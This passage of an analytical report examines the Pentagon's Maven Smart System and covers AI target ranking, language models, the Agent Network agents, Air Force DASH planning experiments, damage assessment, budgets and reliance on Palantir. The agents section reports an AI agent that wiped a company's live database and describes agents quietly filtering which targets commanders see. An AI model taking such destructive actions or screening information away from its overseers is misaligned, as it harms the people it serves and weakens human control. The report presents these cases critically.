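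Other choices can matter just as much and are harder to see. Software usually removes unsuitable options before it ranks the rest, and a rule that excludes anything slower than 30 minutes would remove the drone, no matter how much weight the commander gives to the family. The risk estimates also depend on the map. If nobody has recorded that people live in the farmhouse, the estimated risk is zero for every option, and the rockets rank first whatever the value of *k*.

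Officers have always traded speed against risk, usually without stating a rate, and two of them might treat the same farmhouse differently. A written weight has an advantage over this intuition because a commander can inspect *k*, argue about it and set it for the whole force. That only works if the staff can see the weight, and real rankings probably include other criteria too, such as danger to the crew or the number of missiles left, which makes it harder to work out why one option ranks first.

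CSIS reports that an algorithm in MSS proposes and ranks assets for a strike, but does not explain how the algorithm weighs them. CSIS gives time, distance and fuel as examples of constraints, and all three concern whether and how soon an asset can strike. Since these are only examples, the algorithm may well account for risk to civilians too.

### What language models add

This kind of ranking doesn't require a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, which learns to generate text by training on an enormous amount of writing. MSS gained language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Their most basic use is to let officers make requests in ordinary sentences. An officer might ask which launchers in a sector have moved since dawn. The model turns the question into a search, other software runs it over the stored detections, and the model writes up the results.

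Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several such tools. One answers questions about documents that users upload. Another provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information, and a third lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. The documentation also describes a library of the rules on which intelligence the US may pass to allies, a question that is notoriously slow to settle by hand. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. He also said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

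Palantir showed what that last use might look like in a 2023 demonstration, which CSIS describes as an illustration of capabilities the company planned at the time. An analyst confirms that an enemy tank is present and asks a chatbot for three courses of action. The chatbot suggests using a fighter jet, long-range artillery, or infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. The analyst sends the options to a commander, who approves the infantry, and the system writes a plan that includes a route to the tank.

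A plan drafted by a language model needs different checks from a ranked list of assets. The ranking program only orders stored assets, so its errors come from the data, the filters or the weights. A language model can invent facts, which engineers call hallucination. For example, it can write that a bridge on the route will bear an armoured vehicle when no document gives the bridge's strength. The reviewing officer therefore has to check each factual statement as well as the overall plan.

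Accounts differ on how much of the targeting depends on the language model. Defense One describes Claude, the Anthropic model that first filled this role, as an add-on. On this account, it works as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate the other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Klare credits the combined system with more: commanders can generate lists of, for example, radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. (The Pentagon has since turned to other suppliers after a contract dispute with Anthropic.)

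These accounts are compatible if the model merely passes a request on to other software. But a request for the "most important" missile batteries has to become a precise search, and someone or something must decide whether importance means range, number of missiles or closeness to US troops. If the model makes that choice, it can considerably affect the target list even as an interface. The US Army has met a similar problem in its research on COA-GPT, a system for drafting courses of action. Its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* identifies communicating intent clearly to machines as a major scientific hurdle, and the researchers have leaders draw on a shared map to reduce misunderstandings.

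### Agents and the Agent Network

A chatbot produces strike options when an officer asks for them, but an agent can produce options nobody requested because it plans its own steps, uses other software and continues towards a goal without a prompt for each step. An agent with the standing task of looking for launchers might detect new tyre tracks by a barn, search signals reports for radio traffic nearby, look up which aircraft are in range, and put two strike options on the commander's screen. The commander would then simultaneously learn of the vehicle and two ways to destroy it.

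This changes who sorts emerging targets in the find step. If the agent reviews 2,000 developments in a day and reports 20, it has in effect discarded 1,980. The commander can question the 20 but cannot easily tell whether the others included a launcher.

The Pentagon announced a system of this type, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Stanley's office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America (Southern Command). Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, is not listed as a partner. Palantir supplies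 the command-and-control software that underlies MSS. Lumbra, a newer company led by military and intelligence veterans, supplies the orchestration software, which coordinates the AI tools.

The announcement also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Agents could still decide which developments reach a commander and which options accompany them, and the release gives no rule for either. An agent that narrows a thousand vehicles to two, each with a strike option attached, has done much of the selecting in the ordinary sense, even though it has not selected a target in the official sense. Some critics go further and argue that agents make the commander's judgement ineffective.

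Others doubt that the agents will be reliable enough. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text it processes, and Sikka concludes that it cannot reliably solve problems that need more computation than that allows. Finding the best way to assign fifty aircraft to fifty targets could be such a problem if the model had to answer in one short sentence.

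But the argument applies less well to agents than to a model that answers directly. An agent can write out many intermediate steps, which gives it more tokens to work with, or it can hand the assignment problem to an ordinary optimisation program. The practical worries in the same report are more convincing. Illia Pashkov, who founded the AI company SINT Labs, has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also points to a company whose agent wiped a live database. He worries about a confident agent running without a record of its actions or a human responsible for the decision. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are starting to use agents, and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

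Little public information is available on Agent Network's progress. Stanley spoke at a conference in September about MSS and about extending his office's work from tactical uses to supply chains, but *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports no news from him about Agent Network. The office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that existing programmes continue under the new name, so Agent Network presumably has too. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have asked the renamed office to share more with the public, as its predecessor did. The June announcement promised rigorous testing, but there appear to be no published results or figures on how many of the agents' options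 commanders have accepted.

### The Air Force's experiments with machine-made plans

Much more is public about a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of a battle manager's job. Crews then work through simulated problems with and without the tools, and the Air Force compares the results.

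DASH 2 tested weapon selection for an already identified target, which is roughly the ranking problem above. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate some 400 times as high, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force account, that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander could read.

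The quality of those plans is harder to establish. Henley writes that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that not all of the machine-made plans were viable, and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather. Both statements can be true, since people also make unworkable plans. Henley also mentions a tool whose share of valid recommendations was 70% and would have risen to over 90% with one adjustment, but this is a projection because the team did not make the adjustment during the test. At 70%, a list of 300 options would contain 90 bad ones, and if their flaws are subtle, only an expert would find them.

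In DASH 3, held in September 2025, crews from the US, Canada and Britain faced a wider set of problems, such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that crews typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. AI tools took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. The Air Force team observed no hallucinations.

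The comparison is between the best tool and typical human performance, and the experiment's design widened the gap further. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the 97% tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them. The data were unclassified approximations, and the organisers mostly left out the weather, though staff occasionally announced a closed airfield or a delay.

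The result still has some value, because tired officers also face unfamiliar problems in real wars, and a tool that can draw on all 20 pages would help them. But an experienced crew would probably do better than 48% on a familiar task, and the tools would probably do worse with unprepared data. Neither account defines "viable and tactically valid", so the 97% figure may not account for legality or harm to civilians. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

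The Air Force then combined several tools in a May 2026 experiment called MASH. One program categorised incoming information, another matched it with available forces and a third generated courses of action. Different companies had built the programs, and an "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. This was embedded AI, tested in a simulator. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one team's experience, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop reported the results.

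The next DASH, in July 2026, added changes to the rules of engagement partway through the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or usable plans, so the published evidence on the quality of machine-made plans still comes mainly from the 2025 experiments with single tools. Those tools are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

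### Assessing the damage

After a strike, battle damage assessment covers physical damage (what the attack broke) and functional damage (what the target can no longer do). For example, a launcher with a burnt cab may be unable to drive away but still able to fire.

Software can help assess the damage by comparing images from before and after the strike, much as it looks for new tyre tracks in the find step. A model trained on pictures of damaged vehicles can label the launcher intact, damaged or destroyed. Images show physical damage better than functional damage. They can show a hole in the roof of a command post, but not whether the staff in the basement are still giving orders, which intercepted radio traffic might reveal. Smoke, cloud and decoys hinder assessment as they do detection.

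Defense One lists damage assessment as one of MSS's three core functions, along with generating targets and matching munitions to them, and notes that this part of the system is older than language models. A large air campaign requires many such assessments. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, according to a White House count cited by Klare. Klare adds that the system can review damage reports and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. The assessment of one strike then becomes an input to the next, so its errors matter more than they would in a report that is only filed away.

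Suppose US forces strike 100 vehicles and destroy 80, and the software correctly classifies 90 percent of both the destroyed vehicles and the survivors. It would list 18 of the 20 survivors for another attack, along with eight wrecks. About three in ten of the repeat strikes would therefore be unnecessary, and they could kill people who had come to help the wounded. The software would also record two working vehicles as destroyed, and a friendly crew might fly within their range. If better weapons destroyed 90 vehicles instead, software with the same accuracy would list nine survivors and nine wrecks, so half the repeat strikes would be unnecessary.

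A careful second look would remove many of these errors, and US doctrine normally calls for one before another strike. But it takes time, and a system that produces target lists within minutes can deliver a new one before the second look is finished.

Wrong assessments can also affect later decisions about other targets. In the example with 80 vehicles destroyed, the software would record 74 successes, made up of the 72 wrecks it recognised and the two survivors it mistook for wrecks. A ranking program that estimated the weapon's effectiveness from those records would use 74% instead of 80%. It might then rank a larger weapon first for the next launcher beside a farmhouse.

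Damage assessment is least reliable for checking whether a target was correctly identified. If the vehicle by the barn was a pipe truck, an image of its wreck can correctly show a destroyed vehicle, but the record may list a destroyed launcher. If developers later train the detector on such records, a picture of a pipe truck would be labeled as a confirmed launcher, and the next model would be more likely to repeat the mistake. It is unclear from public accounts of MSS whether its developers use strike results this way.

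## One platform for the whole organisation

The ranking of rockets, jet and drone was based on the assumption that each had munitions to fire, which the targeting staff can't confirm by themselves. A supply clerk knows how many missiles are at the drone's airfield, a maintenance crew knows which of them work, and a budget office decides whether to buy more. An enterprise platform is meant to give all these people the same records.

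### What a platform adds to a set of tools

A military can also connect separate tools directly, but the number of connections rises quickly as tools are added. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and each pair may need its own program to translate the data. With a shared format, ten programs are enough, one for each tool. But every tool then depends on that format, and somebody has to decide what it includes.

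Much of the difficulty is agreeing on definitions. One headquarters may count a missile as "available" when it is in the store, while another counts it only when it has passed inspection and nobody has reserved it. A shared platform needs a single definition, or at least separate names for the two counts. It can also show people different parts of the same data according to their role. A supply clerk might see the missile count but not the suspected launcher, and an allied officer might see the launcher but not the intercepted call that revealed it.

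Common workflows help when people or tasks move. An officer who transfers from Germany to Hawaii does not have to learn a new sequence of steps, and a busy headquarters can hand part of its work to another. The supplier can also update the software once for all users, although a faulty update would reach all of them.

Training and funding matter as much as the software. A separate tool often depends on the budget of the office that wanted it, and that office can lose much of its knowledge of how to use the tool when a few officers change jobs. A department-wide platform can have its own budget line and be taught in staff officers' courses.

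### A missile count on its way to the commander

The drone with the small missile was the option least likely to hurt the family in the farmhouse. The invented figures below show how a supply record could determine whether the commander sees that option.

| Stage | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A clerk records containers arriving at the airfield | 20 containers |
| Conversion | The platform turns containers into missiles, two in each | 40 missiles |
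| Condition | Maintenance crews mark ten for inspection and six as faulty | 24 serviceable |
| Reservation | Planners set aside eight for another operation | 16 available |
| Strike options | The ranking program checks that the drone can have a missile | Drone stays on the list |
| After the strike | The crew reports one missile fired | 15 available |

Each of the first four counts is correct for somebody, but only the fourth is a count of what the targeting staff can use. If the clerk's record of the delivery never reached the platform, the program would find no missiles and rule out the drone. The jet would then come first, even for a commander who gave the family's safety a high weight. The missing record would raise the risk to the family from 2% to 8%.

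The data also has to flow the other way. If two headquarters can see the last missile, both may plan to fire it, so the platform has to reserve it as soon as one selects it. Over several weeks, the same records would show supply staff which airfield is running low and help budget staff decide how many missiles to order.

The Pentagon has built parts of this path. In May 2026, Stanley told a House subcommittee that his office was setting up two-way data sharing with GATES, which tracks cargo and passengers on military flights, and TRAC2ES, which manages patient evacuation (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). But in September he named supply chains as a weakness. Harper quotes him as saying, "What we're not good at is understanding the entire data architecture," and he wanted to connect logistics data all the way back to procurement. He also said the war with Iran had shown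 the need for a better view of the munitions inventory (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The complete path from factory delivery to a list of strike options therefore still seems to be a goal.

### Logistics, readiness and budgets

MSS has nevertheless spread well beyond targeting. Edwards lists logistics, supply chains, budgeting data and force readiness (whether units have the people, training and working equipment to fight) among its uses. Users also use it for modelling and simulation.

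The military still uses more than one platform. The War Data Platform, which grew out of an older system called Advana, supplies data for warfighting and intelligence. GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users by May, many times more than MSS. Indo-Pacific Command has its own AI tool, which Stanley's office helps fund, for decisions about supplies and risk.

The division of work between these systems also changes. Stanley told Congress that the old Advana environment would keep handling financial management and audits so that the War Data Platform could concentrate on military operations. Six months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that the auditors' plans depended on the newer platform. Combining the two functions makes sense because an auditor and an officer planning a strike both need an accurate count of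 missiles. But the officer needs the count faster, and an outage matters far more to the officer than to the auditor.

Individual commands also still build their own tools. Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts working beside staff at Transportation Command, which moves US forces around the world, prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war. Such apps can meet a need quickly, but each must fit the shared definitions before anyone elsewhere can rely on its output.

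### The Feinberg memo

Deputy Secretary Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026 was the main attempt to settle who runs MSS and who pays for it. It ordered that MSS become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, on 30 September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg wanted to turn MSS "from a promising initiative into an enduring, joint, and fully supported capability", according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*.

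The four-page memo contained almost two dozen tasks. The most important was to move oversight of MSS from NGA to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), Stanley's office, within 30 days, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*. The two had shared the work since 2022. CSIS says the CDAO paid for MSS licences and managed its text functions, while NGA handled the geospatial work, including the computer-vision models.

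Feinberg also transferred NGA's role as authorising official for MSS and its cloud infrastructure to Emil Michael's research and engineering office. An authorising official decides whether a system's security risks are acceptable and whether it may run on military networks. The Army took over the contracts, which were to move to its existing enterprise agreement with Palantir.

NGA's own Maven programme is separate and became a program of record in 2023, according to a Palantir press release that DefenseScoop quotes. Manson told DefenseScoop that, as she read the memo, nothing should change for NGA's programme, though she intended to check. If she is right, NGA will continue to produce the models that detect the launcher, while another organisation runs the platform that displays it.

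There appears to be no public confirmation that the Pentagon met the September deadline. When Harper reported on MSS on 22 September, the transition was still due to be completed by the end of the month. The Marine Corps widened its access on 1 October, the first day of the new fiscal year, which fits a completed transition but could also have happened without one. DefenseScoop reports that Feinberg had let Michael's office adjust the timetable if a task would harm the delivery of MSS to its users. Northern Command expected no disruption from the change and Transportation Command had no concerns, but the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

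### Users and money

In May 2024, MSS had licences for hundreds of users, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. The total exceeded 20,000 in May 2025, reached about 50,000 in January 2026 and passed 100,000 in September. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, linked the latest growth to Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran.

The war may explain why people signed up, but it did not speed up growth. The number of users grew about two and a half times in the eight months before January and roughly doubled in the eight months after. Palantir says the user base has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, it would have reached about 127,000 by September.

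The user counts are imprecise. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, but there were only hundreds of licences that May. He may have included people who saw its output without a licence, or users of other Maven software. In his May 2026 testimony, Stanley reported a fourfold rise in users and a total of over 50,000. Since the total was already about 50,000 in January, the fourfold rise probably refers to a narrower group, such as people working on Iran.

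An account also doesn't show that its holder uses MSS for targeting. A National Guard officer who checks the weather on MSS counts as a user, and so does a planner at Transportation Command, where it is one of several tools. The Pentagon hasn't published how many users work on strikes. Stanley told Congress that the platform let hundreds of users work in it at the same time. That is far fewer than 50,000, though it may describe people sharing one workspace rather than everyone logged in.

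Plans for new accounts widen that gap. The Marine Corps has told organisations at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts on the networks they may use, including secret and top secret ones, and each command must name someone to lead the work (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security, included MSS in its November force plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The service wants to combine sensor data and intelligence with reports from its crews. Much of its work is search and rescue or law enforcement, so its users will look for boats more often than they select missiles.

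The contract's value has grown even faster than the number of users. The Pentagon's first production contract for MSS, signed in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years. Defense Daily's *Amid Soaring Demand, Palantir Gets $795 Million Boost For Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that the Pentagon added $795 million a year later, raising the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through May 2029. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, so actual spending can be lower.

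A budget programme called Mission Command Applications now pays for MSS licences, as well as engineering, cloud computing and applications by other companies. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports the programme's past and planned funding.

| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $103 million |
| 2026 | Over $240 million |
| 2027 (request) | Over $2 billion |
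| 2028 to 2031 (planned requests) | Over $1.9 billion a year |

Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for wider access to MSS. CSIS's figure of $2.3 billion also covers the Joint Fires Network, a separate system for managing battles. The one-year request for MSS exceeds the entire contract ceiling that was supposed to last until 2029. The move to Army contracting therefore matters, because the Army's deal with Palantir is worth up to $10 billion.

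Spending $1.5 billion on 100,000 users would come to $15,000 each. The actual cost per user should be lower because the money is meant to add users, and Stanley has spoken of scaling this kind of technology to more than three million people. The Pentagon has only requested this money, and Congress decides how much it gets.

### From a shared picture to a place for giving orders

The Pentagon bought all this access for a larger plan called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The plan began in 2019 and aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. CJADC2 is a way of working rather than a product, but MSS now supplies much of the software for it. Feinberg wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be the "cornerstone" of the strategy.

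MSS could serve the plan as a shared picture or as a command-and-control platform. A shared picture would show the suspected launcher to an air planner and a naval officer at the same time, and the commander would then send the order through another system. A command-and-control platform would also carry the order to the crew, record who approved it and update the status of the aircraft. Commanders who lose a shared picture can still give orders by their usual route, but if a command-and-control platform fails, they may lose both their view of the battlefield and their means of giving orders.

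A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the two are "fundamentally different things". The official worried that the military could start "doing targeting off of it", whereas MSS had previously only generated targets and passed them to people for review.

The official combined two changes that can happen separately. A platform can carry orders and still require a lawyer and a commander to review each one. However, when staff move a target's record from one system to another, they may notice a mistake. A single platform removes that accidental check, and a review takes place only if the workflow includes it.

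MSS is already somewhat more than a shared picture, because the public demonstrations include ordering a strike. Stanley told Congress that his office and European Command were turning MSS into a "unified, AI-powered command and control capability" to replace the command's older common picture. He said the next step was to add agents to automate some of its processes. The official's distinction is therefore most useful for asking which orders commanders already send through MSS, which the Pentagon has not made public.

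### What the auditors found

Buying a platform does not by itself connect the services. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed CJADC2 in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). It found that six years after the effort began, the Pentagon had no framework to guide investment or measure progress, and the services were pursuing projects largely in isolation. GAO warned that the Pentagon would probably reach its goals much more slowly, "if at all".

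Officials told GAO that overly restrictive classification greatly hindered data sharing, but they knew of nobody working on the problem. The leaders of CJADC2 said they lacked the authority to fix it. In the missile example, the clerk's count could be accurate and in the right format and still never reach an allied pilot, because nobody had permission to release it.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a framework, share the lessons of its experiments, and identify and address the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with two recommendations and partly agreed with the third. GAO lists all three as open, meaning it has not confirmed any action on them.

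Feinberg's memo addresses part of this criticism. He ordered a plan to speed up CJADC2 and asked whether it needed a single manager accountable for results. MSS could then move permanently into that manager's office. The former official who worried about targeting welcomed the idea of a single manager, and having one would at least give GAO somebody to hold responsible. There appears to be no public version of the plan, and in May Stanley was still saying the department would evaluate centralisation.

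The Army is meanwhile modernising its own battlefield network through a near-term and a longer-term programme. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) covers both, and GAO wants better information on their schedule and cost. The programmes may connect well with MSS, and a service can reasonably need its own network at the front. But the Army is running a large project of its own beside the common platform, which is the pattern GAO criticised in 2025.

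### Dependence on Palantir

The case for making MSS permanent is strongest on training and maintenance. Emelia Probasco, a senior fellow at CSET and former Navy officer, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status was not strictly necessary but would signal to the services that they should take care of both. In her view, MSS lacked formal training and enough computing power because it did not have that status. Users who had to learn from colleagues, and whose unit might lose its licences the next year, had good reason to keep their old systems running too.

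Probasco also worried about the downside of stability. She argued that MSS grew so quickly because it had "very little structure", and doubted it would have done so as a program of record. Stanley made a similar complaint to Congress, in the same statement in which he described making MSS a program of record. He said traditional programmes are built for scale but "not built for speed". MSS has added tens of thousands of users since the memo, so the change has not stopped its spread. It is harder to tell from outside whether developers still respond as quickly to a request from a single unit.

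Another concern is dependence on one company. The former official feared that MSS would become "the platform of platforms" for command and control, which would lock the Pentagon into Palantir for a decade. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called for scrutiny of the company's ties to the Trump administration. Those ties are a reason to examine the contracts closely, but they don't show that the Pentagon chose badly.

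The dispute with Anthropic showed the Pentagon, on a small scale, what changing a supplier involves. CSIS quotes Michael as saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and could not easily switch to others, because connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work. He promised this would never happen again with any one model. A language model is only one component of MSS, however. To replace Palantir, the Pentagon might have to rebuild the workflows and data connections, including thousands of small decisions such as what counts as an available missile, and then retrain 100,000 people.

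Two arrangements reduce the risk. According to Vincent, the Marine Corps describes MSS as a government-owned platform that a contractor operates, with data and interfaces that belong to the department. Ownership should let the Pentagon take its records to another supplier, although that supplier's software might not be able to use them straight away. The 2027 budget would also pay other companies to build applications on MSS, which would give the Pentagon more choice of applications, but each new one would make MSS harder to leave.

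### The shortage of secure computers

A central platform also needs computing power, which Mazol called one of the department's biggest challenges. According to Harper, Mazol explained that the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The shortage could limit how many people use the most demanding AI functions, even if everyone has a licence.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) include $29.5 billion for the proposed remedy, a programme called AI Arsenal. This is nearly 20 times the request for wider MSS access. The programme would pay for secure data centres and their processors. Stanley describes centres of three sizes. National centres of 100 megawatts or more would train models, regional ones of at least 10 megawatts would adapt them to local equipment and dialects, and portable units of up to one megawatt would analyse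 sensor data near the front and could work without a connection.

The portable units matter because a distant data centre is of little use to a headquarters that has lost its connection, and because an enemy can attack the data centre. Stanley told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. A separate $60 million request would fund a browser-based virtual command centre suited to users with poor connections. The AI Arsenal request was still before Congress in September.

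### NATO, Britain and Ukraine

NATO followed the US and bought from the same company. According to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*, NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of a version called MSS NATO on 25 March 2025, for the command that runs the alliance's operations. NATO planned to have it in use within 30 days. Buying a working product is faster than building one, and staff who move between US and NATO posts will find a familiar map. But even with the same supplier, an American officer still needs permission to pass a secret detection to an ally, and GAO found nobody working to remove that obstacle.

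Britain began by deciding what it wanted to connect. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, it promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. A ship might find a target for an aircraft or a drone to attack. The web has a similar purpose to CJADC2, and several companies can supply the parts, but Palantir is likely to be an important supplier. In September 2025 the company agreed a partnership with the Ministry of Defence that identified up to £750 million of possible work over five years, though this is not a signed order. The web is not finished, so Britain can't yet show how well the approach works.

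Ukraine's Delta system is better evidence that a military can share a battlefield picture without buying the whole platform from one vendor. Delta grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that began building drones and software after Russia first invaded in 2014. The defence ministry took the system over and developed it further, and the government approved it for general use in February 2023. It combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and people on a digital map that soldiers can open on an ordinary computer or tablet. Ukraine keeps the data in the cloud, out of reach of most Russian missiles.

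Delta does not show that the Pentagon could easily do without Palantir, because Ukraine built it for one war on its own territory. The system does not have to serve eleven commands around the world or help an official in Washington plan a missile budget. Ukraine also uses Palantir's software for some work, but its defence ministry controls Delta's development and can decide what to connect next. To have the same freedom, the Pentagon would need enough engineers of its own to maintain the data definitions and connections for which it now relies heavily on a contractor.

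## The claimed gains in speed, staffing and precision

Supporters of MSS say it has already let 20 people do the work of 2,000, increased tenfold the number of targets US forces can strike in a day, and protected civilians by providing better information. All three claims are comparisons with an earlier baseline that the published accounts describe vaguely or leave out.

### Ten times faster at one step

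How much a faster step helps depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose it takes 60 minutes from the first look at the suspected launcher to the missile's arrival: 40 to identify the vehicle, 15 to approve the strike and five to deliver the weapon. New software makes identification ten times faster, and a later upgrade makes it another five times faster.

| Step | Before | After the new software | After the upgrade |
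|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 40 min | 4 min | 0.8 min |
| Approval | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Delivery | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Total | 60 min | 24 min | 20.8 min |
| Overall gain | | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |

The new software makes the whole chain 2.5 times as fast, and approval becomes the longest step. The upgrade saves only about three more minutes. Even with instant identification, the chain would still take 20 minutes. To make it ten times faster, the staff would have to complete every step in six minutes, and delivery alone takes five.

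A 2.5-fold speedup can still decide the outcome. If the launcher leaves after 40 minutes, the old chain would miss it, and the new chain would hit it with 16 minutes to spare.

Output per hour is a separate measure. If one team works at each step, the identification team used to pass on 1.5 targets an hour and now passes on 15. The approving officer can handle only four an hour, so strikes rise from 1.5 to four an hour, a factor of about 2.7, while the queue grows by 11 targets an hour. A press officer could truthfully report a tenfold, 2.5-fold or 2.7-fold gain from the same software. More approving officers would shorten the queue but offset some of the staff savings.

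Public claims about speed seldom include enough detail to tell these measures apart. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Whitworth, then head of NGA, as saying that one unit's targeting cell had gone "from hours to minutes" in an exercise, counting from sensing to engagement. That interval covers most of the chain, so the gain would be large, but the claim concerns one cell, and he gave neither exact times nor the number of targets. Manson told Hendrix that Central Command has said AI cuts some processes in the Iran war from days or hours to seconds. AI could well shorten a search through thousands of intelligence reports by that much, but not a jet's flight to its target.

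### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about staffing is Probasco's report that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using MSS in the Scarlet Dragon exercises with a cell of roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many consider the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS calls this the most striking public measure of MSS's productivity, but it quotes Probasco, so the two papers are one source for this claim.

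The 2003 number looks too high for a single cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air war, puts the staff of the entire air operations centre at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. They ran a campaign of 1,801 aircraft and 41,404 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days, which included refuelling, keeping aircraft out of the way of cruise missiles, rescuing crews and dropping 31.8 million leaflets. The similar numbers suggest that Probasco's "more than two thousand" refers to this centre. If it does, only some of those people were hunting fleeting targets, and the true ratio is well below 100 to 1.

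The comparison also leaves out the work of developing the system the 20 soldiers used. At least 21 software and AI companies, and possibly as many as 70, took part, revising the system in 90-day cycles. Some of that work should be counted on the new cell's side, but each cell's share may be small because one team of developers can serve many cells.

Probasco does not define "performance", which could mean targets per hour, delay per target or accuracy. In 30 days, the 2003 centre carried out 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (only leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and 686 against other mobile or important targets, a total of little more than one mission an hour. Twenty people with good software could plausibly match this rate in an exercise. The Army hopes to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco reports only as a goal. That is far more ambitious, even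 though it includes decisions to dismiss a target.

The evidence for the match consists of Probasco's interviews with unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and a visit to one development exercise. Her paper is about how the military built MSS, so she had no particular reason to measure its output. The organisers of an exercise know what every practice target is and could count misses and false alarms, but there appears to be no published count. MSS very probably saves a lot of staff time, because officers no longer have to retype coordinates and search through separate systems, but it is still unclear how much.

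### The first day of the Iran war

CSIS writes that MSS helped US forces hit over 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and calls this a "tenfold increase" over what they could manage before the system existed, but gives no baseline. The comparison may come from NGA officials whom Manson interviewed for her book. The news site Hvylya, citing an excerpt in WIRED, gives a version of it in which computer vision raised the number of targets US forces hit from under 100 a day to 1,000.

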